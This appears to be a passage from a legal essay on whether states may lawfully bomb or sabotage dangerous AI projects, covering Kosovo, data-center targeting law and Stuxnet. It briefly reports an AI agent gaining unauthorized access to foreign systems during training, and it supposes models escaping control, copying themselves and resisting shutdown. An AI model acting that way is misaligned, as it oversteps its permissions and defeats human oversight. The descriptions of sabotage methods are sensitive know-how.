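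Supporters of early strikes could still cite the incident as evidence that a model can cause trouble abroad before its developer releases it. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the unauthorized access happened during internal training and evaluation. But the same facts count against calling such an event an attack. Australia's defense minister, Richard Marles, compared the agent to someone scaling a low fence and stressed that nobody had asked it to.

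### The host state's duty of due diligence

Australia might have had a claim against the United States if the US government had known of the danger and done nothing. Under the duty of due diligence, states must take reasonable steps to prevent people on their territory from seriously harming other states, but they don't have to succeed. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. OpenAI itself documented the Medicare breach only in August, so the US government could hardly have known about it in June. It would find it harder to claim ignorance if the same thing happened again.

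Whether the duty applies to computer networks is disputed. In 2015 a UN group of government experts adopted a similar rule for cyberspace, but only as a voluntary norm, and Britain and Israel doubt that a binding version exists. The older cases concern physical damage. In the best-known one, a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulfur fumes across the border and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ordered Canada to compensate the United States, and in 1941 it ordered controls on the smelter's emissions and instruments to monitor them.

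A state can base a claim on due diligence without showing an attack or a hostile purpose. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities cover even activities with a low probability of disaster. Under the articles, the host state should assess the risk, require the operator to get permission, and notify and consult the states that might be harmed. But the articles are not a treaty, and they apply only to harm through physical consequences. They might cover harm from a model that disabled a foreign power grid, but probably not data theft.

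A worried neighbor may also complain before any breach has occurred. Under the Commission's rules on state responsibility, a state generally breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens, which is too late if the event is an irreversible catastrophe. The duty to assess risks is more useful beforehand. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had breached this duty by building a road along the Nicaraguan border without a proper environmental study, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. But Nicaragua received only a declaration that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully.

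A state that proves a breach can demand that the host stop it, promise not to repeat it and pay compensation. It can sue if both states have accepted a court's jurisdiction. It may also take proportionate countermeasures short of force, such as suspending trade benefits that it would otherwise owe the host. A state that makes AI chips could often refuse to sell them to the host without breaking any obligation, and this would probably put more pressure on the project than a lawsuit would.

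In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's permission, partly to collect the mines as evidence. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths because it must have known about the minefield and had given no warning. Britain defended the minesweeping as self-help, but the Court held that it had violated Albania's sovereignty. The Court also rejected Britain's claimed right to intervene, reasoning that in practice only the most powerful states would be able to use it.

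## Kosovo and the idea of illegal but legitimate force

In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to protect the Albanian population of Kosovo, without authorization from the Security Council. Most international lawyers thought the bombing was illegal, but many of them also thought it was right. A coalition with no legal basis for bombing a data center might hope to be judged the same way.

### The bombing of Yugoslavia

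Kosovo was a province of Serbia, which with Montenegro made up what remained of Yugoslavia. Most people there were ethnic Albanians. In 1998 an Albanian guerrilla group, the Kosovo Liberation Army, stepped up its attacks, and Serbian police and the Yugoslav army responded with a campaign that also targeted Albanian civilians. By September the UN secretary-general estimated that more than 230,000 people had lost their homes. The Security Council called the situation a threat to the peace, warned of an "impending humanitarian catastrophe" and demanded a ceasefire.

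NATO threatened air strikes that October. Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, then agreed to withdraw forces from Kosovo and admit international monitors. The Council endorsed this agreement without mentioning the threat that helped produce it. The guerrillas took advantage of the withdrawal, and Yugoslav forces came back. On January 15, 1999, Yugoslav forces killed 45 people in the village of Račak, where the monitors found evidence of executions. Peace talks in France failed when Yugoslavia refused to sign the proposed agreement, and NATO started bombing on March 24. It stopped on June 10, after Milosevic agreed to pull his troops out.

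NATO's nineteen members never agreed on a legal justification. As Franchini and Tzanakopoulos show in *The Kosovo Crisis*, only Britain and Belgium clearly claimed a right of humanitarian intervention, a right to use force in another country to stop atrocities there. France relied on the Security Council's earlier resolutions, though none of them authorized force. Germany's foreign minister said that NATO's decision "must not become a precedent". The United States told the International Court of Justice only that "a number of factors" justified the allies' actions. Michael Matheson, a former State Department lawyer, later explained that this vagueness was deliberate, because many members, including the United States, did not accept humanitarian intervention as a legal doctrine and did not want to create a precedent that others could misuse.

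Two days into the bombing, Russia, India and Belarus proposed a resolution condemning it as a "flagrant violation" of the ban on force. Only Russia, China and Namibia voted for it, and the other twelve members of the Security Council, five of them in NATO, voted against. Slovenia and Malaysia complained that the draft ignored Yugoslavia's own violations. Gabon and Argentina also voted against it, although Franchini and Tzanakopoulos list both among the states that had opposed the attacks in the Council two days earlier. The vote suggests that most members would tolerate the bombing, but it is poor evidence that they thought it legal. Governments outside the Council were mostly critical. That September the Group of 77, which then represented 132 developing countries, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention.

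### "Illegal but legitimate"

In 2000, the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, a group of experts that Sweden's prime minister had helped to set up, called the intervention "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, but the commission thought it was justified because diplomatic options had run out and the bombing had freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression.

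The commission also proposed conditions for future cases. Civilians must be suffering severe and sustained abuses, or great hardship because their state has collapsed. The intervening states must aim above all to protect the victims and choose methods likely to end the catastrophe quickly while sparing civilians. The commission also wanted a serious attempt at a peaceful settlement, collective support for the operation, and no formal condemnation by the Security Council or the International Court of Justice.

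Bruno Simma, a German professor who later became a judge of that court, took a similar view of NATO's threat of October 1998. Simma (1999), in *NATO, the UN and the use of force*, argued that the threat breached the Charter but that "only a thin red line" separated it from legality, since NATO had tried to follow the logic of the Council's resolutions. He accepted that terrible dilemmas sometimes leave governments no choice but to act outside the law. But he thought such breaches had to stay isolated, and that governments should explain what made each case unusual so that it would be harder to use as a precedent.

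Antonio Cassese, an Italian judge at the UN war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia, thought Simma had made the breach sound too small. He replied in *Ex iniuria ius oritur* (Cassese 1999) that NATO had deliberately attacked a sovereign state outside the Charter, and that powerful states that got away with this once would have little reason to stop. However, he considered the bombing morally justified and suggested that a new rule might gradually develop from it. The rule would allow force to stop crimes against humanity that were killing hundreds or thousands of people, if the Council was deadlocked and peaceful means had failed. A group of states would have to act, with at least the acquiescence of most UN members, and do no more than stop the atrocities. The rule would not cover a dominant power acting alone or with a client state, or any crisis unfolding slowly enough for diplomacy. A few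 months later he concluded that it was too early to say such a rule existed.

Critics think calling illegal force legitimate mostly helps strong states. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos call legitimacy a "weasel word", because people can all approve of it while disagreeing about what it requires and who should judge. The British lawyer Vaughan Lowe warned that if NATO excused its campaign by calling it unique, other states would call their own wars unique too. In March 2014, President Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo to defend Russia's annexation of Crimea. The UN General Assembly refused to recognize the annexation, by 100 votes to 11 with 58 abstentions, but Russia kept Crimea. A weaker country making the same argument would probably have had to give the territory back.

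### The 2005 World Summit

Canada responded to the dispute by sponsoring a commission on intervention, which in 2001 proposed a "responsibility to protect". Each state would be responsible for protecting its own people, and if it failed, other states would take on that responsibility. The commission said states should always ask the Security Council before using force, but left some room for argument about what they might do if the Council failed to act. It was also willing to consider force after a natural or environmental disaster if many people were dying or might die and the government would not cope with the disaster or accept help.

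Governments endorsed a narrower version of the responsibility to protect at the UN's World Summit in 2005. They limited it to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They said they were prepared to take collective action "through the Security Council", but recognized no right to act without the Council. When a cyclone struck Myanmar in 2008 and its military rulers obstructed foreign aid, France's foreign minister suggested invoking the doctrine but found little support. A reckless AI company is not committing any of the four crimes, so the doctrine would not apply to it even if its model might kill more people than a genocide.

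Britain still claims a right of humanitarian intervention without the Council's approval. Few other governments do, even when they approve of a particular attack.

### Lawful force, excused force and a change in the law

*When may states use force?*, published by The Strategist, describes wide agreement since Kosovo that force can be legitimate without being legal. That agreement hides much confusion about what follows when other governments approve of an attack.

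If an attack was lawful, other states may do the same in the same circumstances. The target has no right to fight back, and the attacker owes nothing for the damage unless it broke another rule, such as one protecting civilians. Britain claimed in 1999 that the use of force over Kosovo was lawful.

If the attack was unlawful but other states excuse it, the rule stays as it was. The target may lawfully shoot down the attacker's planes and may have a claim to compensation, but other governments punish the attacker lightly or not at all. The American lawyer Thomas Franck compared this to mitigation in criminal law. In 1884, for example, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy. They received the mandatory death sentence, but the government reduced it to six months in prison, and killing for food remained murder under the law. Vidmar notes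 that domestic law distinguishes justification from excuse in contracts and torts as well as in crime, which makes it more plausible to draw the same distinction between states.

An unlawful attack changes the law only if states generally come to accept a new rule that allows it. The bombing of Kosovo did not change the law, because most NATO members declined to propose a rule and most other states opposed one. The Security Council set up a UN administration in Kosovo after the war to deal with the situation NATO had created, but it did not declare the bombing lawful. The later American approval of the Osirak raid did not change the law either.

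David Wippman, a law professor at Cornell, saw more lasting damage. His *Kosovo and the Limits of International Law* (2001) treated the bombing as part of a wider loosening of legal and political limits on force after the Cold War. Just Security's *On the principle of non use of force in current international law* argues that it is wrong to declare the ban on force dead, citing the General Assembly's vote on Crimea. The reactions to the strikes on Iran support both views.

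### The same argument for AI

A supporter of strikes on AI projects could argue that the many people who excused NATO's use of force in Kosovo in 1999 should excuse the strikes too, because the circumstances would be roughly the same. The AI project would threaten a catastrophe, a veto would prevent the Security Council from stopping it, and a group of states would use only limited force.

The comparison with Kosovo is weakest on the evidence that a catastrophe is coming. By March 1999 monitors had seen bodies at Račak, hundreds of thousands of people had fled, and the Security Council had warned of worse. Milosevic's government had also backed Serb forces who committed mass murder in Bosnia. NATO did have to forecast part of the harm. Yugoslav forces drove more than 800,000 people out of Kosovo after the bombing began, and the Independent International Commission could not say whether NATO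 had provoked this. But anyone who predicted further atrocities was extrapolating from ones already happening. Nobody has seen an AI system escape human control and kill a large population, and experts who study the same models disagree about whether one ever will.

The states that excused NATO's intervention in Kosovo never accepted a rule allowing force before harm is visible. The commission required abuses that were already severe, and Cassese would have ruled out force in a crisis that left time for diplomacy. A supporter of force against AI projects might argue that this is the wrong standard, because people can stop a massacre after it starts but may have no chance to stop superintelligence. If that is true, waiting for visible harm would be foolish, but the argument supports a different rule from the one applied to Kosovo.

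The case for acting without the Security Council depends partly on why the Council failed to act. In Kosovo, its members had agreed that there was a threat to the peace but disagreed about whether to bomb. An AI coalition might face a Council that had looked at its evidence and didn't believe it, and the coalition couldn't fairly call that paralysis. It would have a much better complaint if one permanent member blocked action to protect its own data center while most others thought the danger real. The coalition could then go to the General Assembly, which in 1950 adopted a procedure for recommending collective measures, including force, when a veto stops the Council. The Assembly can't order states to act as the Council can, and lawyers dispute whether its recommendation could make an otherwise illegal strike lawful. But a two-thirds vote would be strong evidence that other states would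 excuse the strike. NATO did not try this in 1999, though Cassese pointed out that its opponents didn't ask for an Assembly meeting either.

It is hard to keep a military campaign limited. Some NATO members expected the bombing to last a few days. After four weeks of poor results, NATO extended it to industrial sites in Serbia. Human Rights Watch later estimated that the bombing had killed about 500 civilians. NATO planes flew high enough to avoid losing any crew in combat, which led critics to ask whether NATO had put its pilots' safety ahead of the people on the ground. A single raid on a data center could be far smaller than the Kosovo campaign, but one raid might not be enough.

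A coalition attacking an AI project would find it harder than NATO did to show that it had no selfish motive. NATO governments had strategic interests in the Balkans but gained little commercially from stopping the expulsion of Albanians, whereas the United States or China would be bombing a competitor. If either country attacked with only one dependent ally, it would also fail Cassese's requirement that a genuine group of states carry out the intervention.

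Even a coalition that met all these conditions could not count on being excused, because other states decide whether to excuse an attack after they have seen the evidence for it and its results. A rule announced in advance and enforced against everyone, as Yudkowsky wants, is the kind of general policy that Simma thought would undermine the Charter system. A government can believe it would break the law in a desperate case without saying so publicly, but if it publishes a standing threat to do so, it can no longer present the strike as an isolated exception.

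### Evidence that could narrow the gap

When Britain considered bombing Syria over chemical weapons in 2013, its government said that humanitarian intervention required "convincing evidence, generally accepted by the international community as a whole". An AI coalition could adopt the same standard. A serious accident involving a similar model would probably persuade more governments than any test. Without one, the most persuasive evidence would come from tests showing, for example, that the model or an earlier version could copy itself to outside computers, resist attempts to shut it down and help cause deaths on a large scale. Scientists from countries outside the coalition should be able to repeat the tests.

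States could also create a permanent inspection body before a crisis, with experts from rival countries and the right to enter data centers. They would have to decide in advance which test results counted as grounds for alarm, and the body would publish any dissenting opinions with its findings. If a project's owner turned the inspectors away, that would be some evidence against the project, but weaker evidence than Yugoslavia's refusal to let the war crimes prosecutor into Kosovo after the killings at Račak, because a company may just want to protect its trade secrets.

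Inspectors could show that a project had broken a limit or failed a safety test, but any conclusion that it would cause a catastrophe would still be a probability that other experts might dispute. Even so, governments would be arguing about results that neither the attacker nor the project's owner had produced alone. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a 40-member scientific panel on AI, but its job is to assess existing research on civilian AI, and it has no power to inspect data centers.

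## When a data center is a lawful target

A coalition authorized by the Security Council to use force against an AI project would still need a lawful target. The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives, however good the reason for going to war, and most data centers are civilian property.

### Military objectives

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective. The United States, Israel and Iran never joined the protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law. To qualify, an object must make "an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

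A missile launcher is a military objective by its nature, and a bridge may be one by its location if it is the only place enemy supplies can cross a river. A data center would usually have to qualify by its use, meaning what it does now, or its purpose, meaning what the enemy intends to do with it later. Michael Schmitt explains the difference in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026). In July 2026 Ukrainian drones struck two warehouses of the Russian online retailer Wildberries and killed eight employees. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the warehouses supplied parts for drones. Schmitt writes that the warehouses were military objectives if they regularly sent parts to the army, but civilian if they only stocked electronics that the army might buy one day.

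The advantage also has to be military. Schmitt rules out political and economic gains, including driving the enemy to negotiate by bombing. This is a problem for anyone who wants to enforce a rule by airstrike, because the purpose of enforcement is to change what a government does.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a genuine military objective, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage the attacker expects. "Excessive" has no numerical definition. The harm includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as deaths in a hospital after a strike on a power plant. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions, including verifying the target and choosing the weapon and timing that endanger civilians least. The engineers in a data center normally remain civilians, so the attacker must count their expected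 deaths, whatever their moral responsibility for the project.

### Doubt and shared buildings

An attacker often can't tell from outside what a data center is running. On the prevailing view, it must treat an object as civilian if there is doubt about its status. Until a 2023 revision, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that this presumption existed, according to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. The manual now tells commanders to presume that an object is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise, though they don't have to be certain. In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt write that the acceptable level of doubt depends on the context, including the value of the target and how many civilians would suffer if the attacker were wrong.

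Cloud companies add a further difficulty because they may rent servers in one building to both an army and a hospital. Legally, such a "dual-use" building must be either a military objective or a civilian object. Most lawyers think the whole building is a military objective if any part of it contributes to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, however many civilians also rely on it.

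They disagree about what the attacker must then weigh. The United States and Israel leave the civilian parts of the building out of the proportionality assessment, but they still count the people inside and any damage to other buildings. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks the civilian parts count too, and that the attacker must try to spare them. The disagreement became prominent in May 2021, when Israel destroyed the Al-Jalaa Tower in Gaza. The twelve-story building contained apartments and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera, according to Articles of War's *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (2021). Israel said Hamas had military assets there, and considered the whole structure a target for that reason.

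If a missile hit a shared data center, the destruction of a hospital's servers would not count as civilian harm under the American and Israeli approach, but a patient's death caused by the outage would count under both that approach and the opposing view. Michael Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, did not mention weighing civilian harm when he defended attacks on Iranian infrastructure on television in 2026. He called any "commingled" infrastructure that moves military equipment "absolutely a legitimate target". Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz's Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* called the statement only partly correct, because whether an attack is lawful depends on more than the site's military use.

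### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in the Emirates on March 1, 2026, giving lawyers a real case to argue about. Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into separate zones so that one can take over if another fails. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates and impaired one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. As a result, even customers who had spread their systems across several zones, as standard recovery plans advise, lost service. Rented servers, file storage and databases all failed. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, lists banking, payments, food delivery, transport and logistics among the services affected. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) adds that government bodies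 also relied on the data centers.

Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role" of the data centers in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The Intercept reported that on March 11 a semi-official Iranian news agency listed dozens of other sites as suitable targets, including Microsoft and Google data centers. According to Georgia Tech, a drone reportedly hit an Amazon site in Bahrain again on April 1, and Iranian media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai the next day. A missile, apparently American or Israeli, also hit the Tehran data center of Iran's state-run Bank Sepah on March 11.

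Klonowska and Schmitt found no public evidence that any army had used the Amazon sites in the Gulf. They doubted that the Pentagon had stored secrets there, because it generally requires cloud companies to keep its data inside the United States or on its own premises. They thought it more plausible that an army had run AI software there, because a nearby data center responds faster. If the sites had no military use and almost certainly never would, the attacks were unlawful. If the sites did have a military use, they thought outsiders knew too little to judge whether the attacks met the rules on proportionality and precautions.

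Moffett and Travers were harsher in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. They called the Iranian strikes likely war crimes and argued that bombing a shared data center may be indiscriminate even if an army uses it, because the attacker cannot bomb only the army's servers. Buzatu reached a more cautious conclusion but stressed that an attacker must verify the target first, which is difficult because cloud systems move work between sites and hide it from outsiders.

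Klonowska and Schmitt were probably right not to give a final verdict, because Iran may have had intelligence it didn't publish. But Iran's own explanation counts heavily against it. By saying that it bombed the building to find out what the building was for, Iran more or less admitted that it didn't know.

The analysts also disagree about backups, which matter for AI because developers can copy model weights. Klonowska and Schmitt think destroying one copy of military data still brings a definite advantage, though a small one that would justify little harm to civilians. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also says backups should not affect whether there is a definite advantage. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, disagree in *Dual-Purpose Objects* (Articles of War, 2026). They think a server may not be a military objective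 at all if the data on it also exists elsewhere. An attacker who knew that copies of the weights were already abroad would have to justify the strike by the value of the chips.

### Whether data is an object

The rules on targeting protect civilian "objects", and lawyers disagree about whether data is one. In the Tallinn Manual, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, most of the experts thought it wasn't, because nobody can see or touch it. Others reply that attackers can destroy data, just as they can destroy physical objects. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Military objectives* explains that, on this second view, data is always either a military objective or a protected civilian object.

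For an airstrike, whether data is an object matters mainly for proportionality. Amazon could not recover some of the files that customers had kept only at the damaged sites. If data is an object, Iran should have counted the foreseeable loss of civilian files as damage in itself. If it isn't, the loss counts only where it leads to other harm, such as the death of a patient whose doctors no longer have her records. If data is an object, model weights that an army uses or will use could also be a military objective in their own right, and the weights of a purely civilian model would be protected. Because a bomb destroys the building either way, the dispute matters more for a cyberattack that deletes the weights and leaves the building standing.

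### A civilian project that endangers everyone

None of these analyses of the Gulf attacks considers a strike to enforce AI limits in peacetime. Klonowska and Schmitt leave aside whether Iran was entitled to use force. Buzatu excludes the separate legal questions raised by strikes in other countries, and UNIDIR, like Moffett and Travers, writes about war. Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examine the Russian and Ukrainian attacks on data centers, which also took place during a war. But Klonowska and Schmitt note that Iran's bombardment itself started an armed conflict with the Emirates and Bahrain. A surprise airstrike on a foreign data center would do the same, so even the first bomb would have to be aimed at a military objective.

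Suppose a company trains a model far above an agreed limit, and inspectors think that the model could escape and kill millions of people. The company has no military customers and doesn't seek any. Its data center is extremely dangerous but contributes nothing to military action, so it remains a civilian object. Deliberately attacking it would violate the law of armed conflict, and would probably be a war crime, even if the attacker had the right to use force. No rule makes a civilian building a lawful target just because leaving it alone would be dangerous. The law's special rules for dangerous installations cover dams, dikes and nuclear power stations, and they give these sites extra protection because an attack could release the danger.

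The most promising reply is that an army will eventually use the model. Alcala and Nasu think a data center can be a military objective before any soldier uses it. A contract for military use may be enough evidence, and so may unusually powerful computers that the enemy could use for battlefield simulations. The Pentagon's manual also refers to "possible" future use. A government that controlled superintelligence would surely be tempted to give it to its generals.

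Schmitt sets a stricter test, requiring the attacker to have reliable evidence that the enemy intends to use the site for military purposes. The possibility of converting it is not enough. His reading seems safer, because almost any large data center could help an army. Under the broader reading, the coalition's own civilian data centers would become lawful targets as soon as war broke out. Alcala and Nasu themselves warn against presuming that such sites are lawful targets.

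Many leading AI companies already work with armed forces, which gives an attacker a stronger legal case than speculation about the future would. The US military reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude to speed up its airstrikes on Iran, and Anthropic had built Claude partly with 500,000 chips in an Amazon data center in Indiana. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar at Harvard, told The Intercept that the training site could be a lawful target if it was still improving a model the military was using, but not merely because it had trained one in the past. A coalition could use this argument against an illegal training run that was producing the next version of a model already in military use. The argument would fail against a company that had not worked with the military. The coalition would also have to justify the bombing by citing the data center's help with drone targeting, although everyone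 would know that its real motive was fear that AI could end the world.

That mismatch could cause legal trouble. Mark Lattimer, who directs a civilian rights organization, points out in *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (Articles of War, 2026) that an attack can have several purposes. The International Criminal Court has held that an attack may be a crime against civilians even if it also aimed at a military target. A military objective does not become civilian because the attacker has an additional motive. But if a data center's connection to the military were weak, a public promise to bomb any data center that broke the limits would give a prosecutor useful evidence.

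State control of the project is a weaker argument that its data center is a lawful target. Control makes it easier to hold the state responsible for what the project does, but governments also own civilian institutions such as universities, hospitals and weather services. A health ministry's data center would be civilian too, however dangerous the model it was training. The case for targeting a defense ministry's project is much stronger, since the ministry presumably wants the model for defense.

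Under the more permissive US theory, lawful targets include objects that help an enemy sustain a war, such as oil exports that pay for it. A very profitable AI company might qualify. Schmitt reports that most states and commentators reject this theory because nearly every business supports a war effort in some way. The theory also fits poorly in peacetime, when there is no war for the company's profits to sustain.

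An attacker might instead argue that stopping an escaped model brings a military advantage because the model would destroy the attacker's armed forces along with everyone else. That might satisfy the second part of the definition, but not the first, because an accident that kills both armies is not a military action by either side. States could try to solve the problem by treaty. MIRI's Article XII allows attacks on AI hardware without requiring any connection to an army. But lawyers would dispute whether the treaty's members could lawfully agree to treat civilian buildings as targets. The International Court of Justice regards the distinction between civilian and military targets as a "cardinal" principle of the law.

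### Three data centers

If an army uses a cluster of AI chips on its base to select targets and train software for its drones, the cluster is a military objective by use. The attacker must still take the technicians inside into account, and if forty work there by day and four at night, it should normally attack at night. If the explosion would also cut power to a nearby hospital, the expected deaths there count as well. Some commercial sites come close to this example. Microsoft reserves cloud regions in Iowa and Virginia for the Pentagon alone, and Kalpouzos thinks a center supporting the Pentagon's main cloud program is a lawful target.

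A commercial campus with some defense customers is much harder to judge. Suppose it has five buildings, and the army runs its intelligence software in one of them. The attacker may aim only at that building, but it also holds a hospital's records, a bank's payment system and the software that sends out ambulances. If the attacker expects twenty people to die because ambulances arrive late, those deaths count on both the American and the ICRC view. Foreseeable deaths in the hospital count too, but a few hours of doctors working on paper probably don't. Klonowska and Schmitt would not count the inconvenience to customers who cannot use their bank cards for a weekend, unless it led to physical harm such as severe hunger. The bank's ruined servers count only on the ICRC view.

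The attacker may weigh only its military advantage against these deaths. If the army can move its software to another region within the hour, that advantage is small and twenty deaths may well be excessive. The attacker cannot count the millions of people it hopes to save from superintelligence, because their safety is not a military advantage. It must also consider less harmful methods, such as hitting only the hall with the army's servers or disabling them by a cyber operation. Its estimate of indirect harm could still be badly wrong. After Ukraine struck Yandex's data centers in October 2026, the outages affected glucose monitors, according to DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), which few people planning an airstrike would anticipate.

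The state that hosts the campus must also take feasible steps to protect civilians from the effects of an attack, for example by putting military data in separate buildings. South Korea built a dedicated defense data center, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not disrupt civilian services. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that where data centers are built in peacetime may determine how much danger civilians face in war. But an attacker must take harm to civilians into account even if the host has ignored its duty to protect them. The owner of a forbidden project could exploit that by renting space to hospitals, although international law forbids using civilians as shields.

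The last example is a sealed training site in a desert. A private company owns it, no outside customers depend on it, and it has no internet connection. The coalition could warn the twelve people on the night shift, wait for them to leave and destroy the building without hurting anyone. Yet this strike has the weakest legal case of the three, because the site does nothing for any military, and the law weighs civilian harm only after a target qualifies as military. A signed contract to deliver the finished model to the air force could change that, though a general's remark that the air force would love to have it probably would not.

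## Cyber sabotage in place of bombing

A coalition with no lawful way to bomb the sealed training site in the desert might sabotage its computers instead. The site's lack of an internet connection might not prevent this. Malware called Stuxnet apparently wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems also had no internet connection.

Cyber sabotage appeals to people who find an airstrike reckless because it causes no explosion, the attacker can deny involvement, and the victim may be able to undo the damage. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on it, and MIRI's Article XII permits it. Sabotage might also avoid the problem that the desert site is not a military objective. The rule that targets must be military objectives applies in armed conflict, and interfering with a training run would not normally start one.

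A saboteur could interrupt the work, alter the data or calculations so that the resulting model is flawed, or make the equipment damage itself. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, warns that AI services could seem to perform well while malicious code spreads through the systems they run on.

### The legal thresholds

Lawyers disagree most about the lowest threshold, a breach of sovereignty. Rule 4 of the second Tallinn Manual (2017) forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. Jensen (2018) writes in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* that an agent who enters another country and plugs in a USB drive carrying malware clearly violates its sovereignty. The manual's experts could not agree on whether operations that affect only data do so.

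France's defense ministry takes a stricter view. Its position paper, reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*, treats any cyberattack by a state on French digital systems as a breach of sovereignty. Opinio Juris' *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019) takes this to include operations that only change data. Britain denies that a separate rule on sovereignty exists for cyber operations. Its attorney general said so in 2018, and a later attorney general, Suella Braverman, repeated it in 2022 in *International Law in Future Frontiers*. Most states reject the British position, according to Lawfare.

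Britain and France both accept the rule against coercing another state over matters that state may decide freely, such as its economic system. Braverman argued that coercion includes depriving a state of control over such matters, even if nobody can name a specific act it was forced into. Her examples include shutting down hospital computers and cutting off power to homes. A government whose AI project failed because of sabotage could say that it had lost control over its technology policy. Its argument would be weaker if it had promised in a treaty not to run the project. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1923 that a state's treaty obligations can limit its freedom over matters that would otherwise be its own business.

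The Tallinn Manual uses the "scale and effects" test from the *Nicaragua* judgment to decide whether a cyber operation is a use of force. The operation counts if its harm is comparable in amount and kind to that of a conventional operation that would count. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) write in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* that no state has objected to this test. For doubtful cases, the manual suggests further factors, including how quickly and directly the harm follows, how deeply the attacker intruded and whether the operation was military. Severity is the only factor that can settle the question by itself. France thinks that an operation could amount to force without physical damage, and Norway says that sabotage that destabilizes a country's financial system could too.

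Under the prevailing view, a state may act in self-defense only against a cyber operation grave enough to be an armed attack. France says that an operation with limited or reversible effects may not qualify, but that one causing considerable economic damage could. Schmitt and Pakkam call the United States an outlier because it would allow self-defense against any illegal use of force. If a cyber operation is serious enough, the victim state may lawfully respond with missiles, so long as the response is necessary and proportionate.

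### Stuxnet

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The Stuxnet malware took over the equipment that controlled their motors, probably after someone at Natanz unknowingly carried it in on a removable drive. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes an attack that sped the motors up for 15 minutes, waited about 27 days, slowed them for 50 minutes, and then repeated the cycle. Meanwhile, Stuxnet showed the plant's staff recordings of normal operation.

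Using IAEA inspection reports, Albright and his colleagues estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 broken centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when it had installed at most 8,692. They thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but could not rule out faulty parts, since up to a tenth of these centrifuges broke in an ordinary year. The ICRC's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, which reprints a 2012 New York Times report, puts the loss at nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning. It dates the damage to the summer of 2010, so the two accounts may describe different breakdowns. The newspaper reported that the United States and Israel had developed Stuxnet together.

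Iran quickly recovered its production of low-enriched uranium, which mattered most. Natanz produced it faster between November 2009 and February 2010 than before, and kept up that rate for months, though it used more raw material to do so. The worst-hit part of the plant took longer to recover, with six of its groups of centrifuges, nearly 1,000 machines, still out of use in August 2010. Albright's institute later concluded, in a report quoted by the Iran Times, that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the buildup of enriched uranium.

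The first Tallinn Manual's experts all agreed that Stuxnet was an act of force, according to The Washington Times (2013), but disagreed about whether it was severe enough to be an armed attack. Fidler (2013) thought one could plausibly call it both because its designers built it to cause physical damage at one particular site.

No state has formally called Stuxnet a use of force. Iran's foreign minister came close in 2012, when he told the Security Council that the cyberattack was "nuclear terrorism" and a grave violation of the Charter's principles. Two members of Iran's UN mission cited Article 2(4) the next year, but in a newspaper article. Iran's nuclear chief had also played down the damage, saying that his staff had stopped the virus before it harmed anything, which would have weakened a claim of self-defense.

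Roscini (2014), in *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures*, gives several reasons why other governments kept quiet about Stuxnet. They had little reliable information, nobody had admitted responsibility, many of Iran's neighbors were pleased by the delay to its nuclear program, and some governments probably wanted to carry out similar operations themselves. He doesn't think their silence made Stuxnet lawful, much as silence after the Al Kibar airstrike didn't settle the law on bombing reactors. He also rejects the idea that force deserves more lenient treatment when it is carried out by computer or serves a good cause such as stopping nuclear proliferation.

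### Countermeasures

A state that has been wronged by another may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. These could include sabotage that only breached the other state's sovereignty or interfered in its affairs, but not an operation like Stuxnet, because countermeasures may not involve force.

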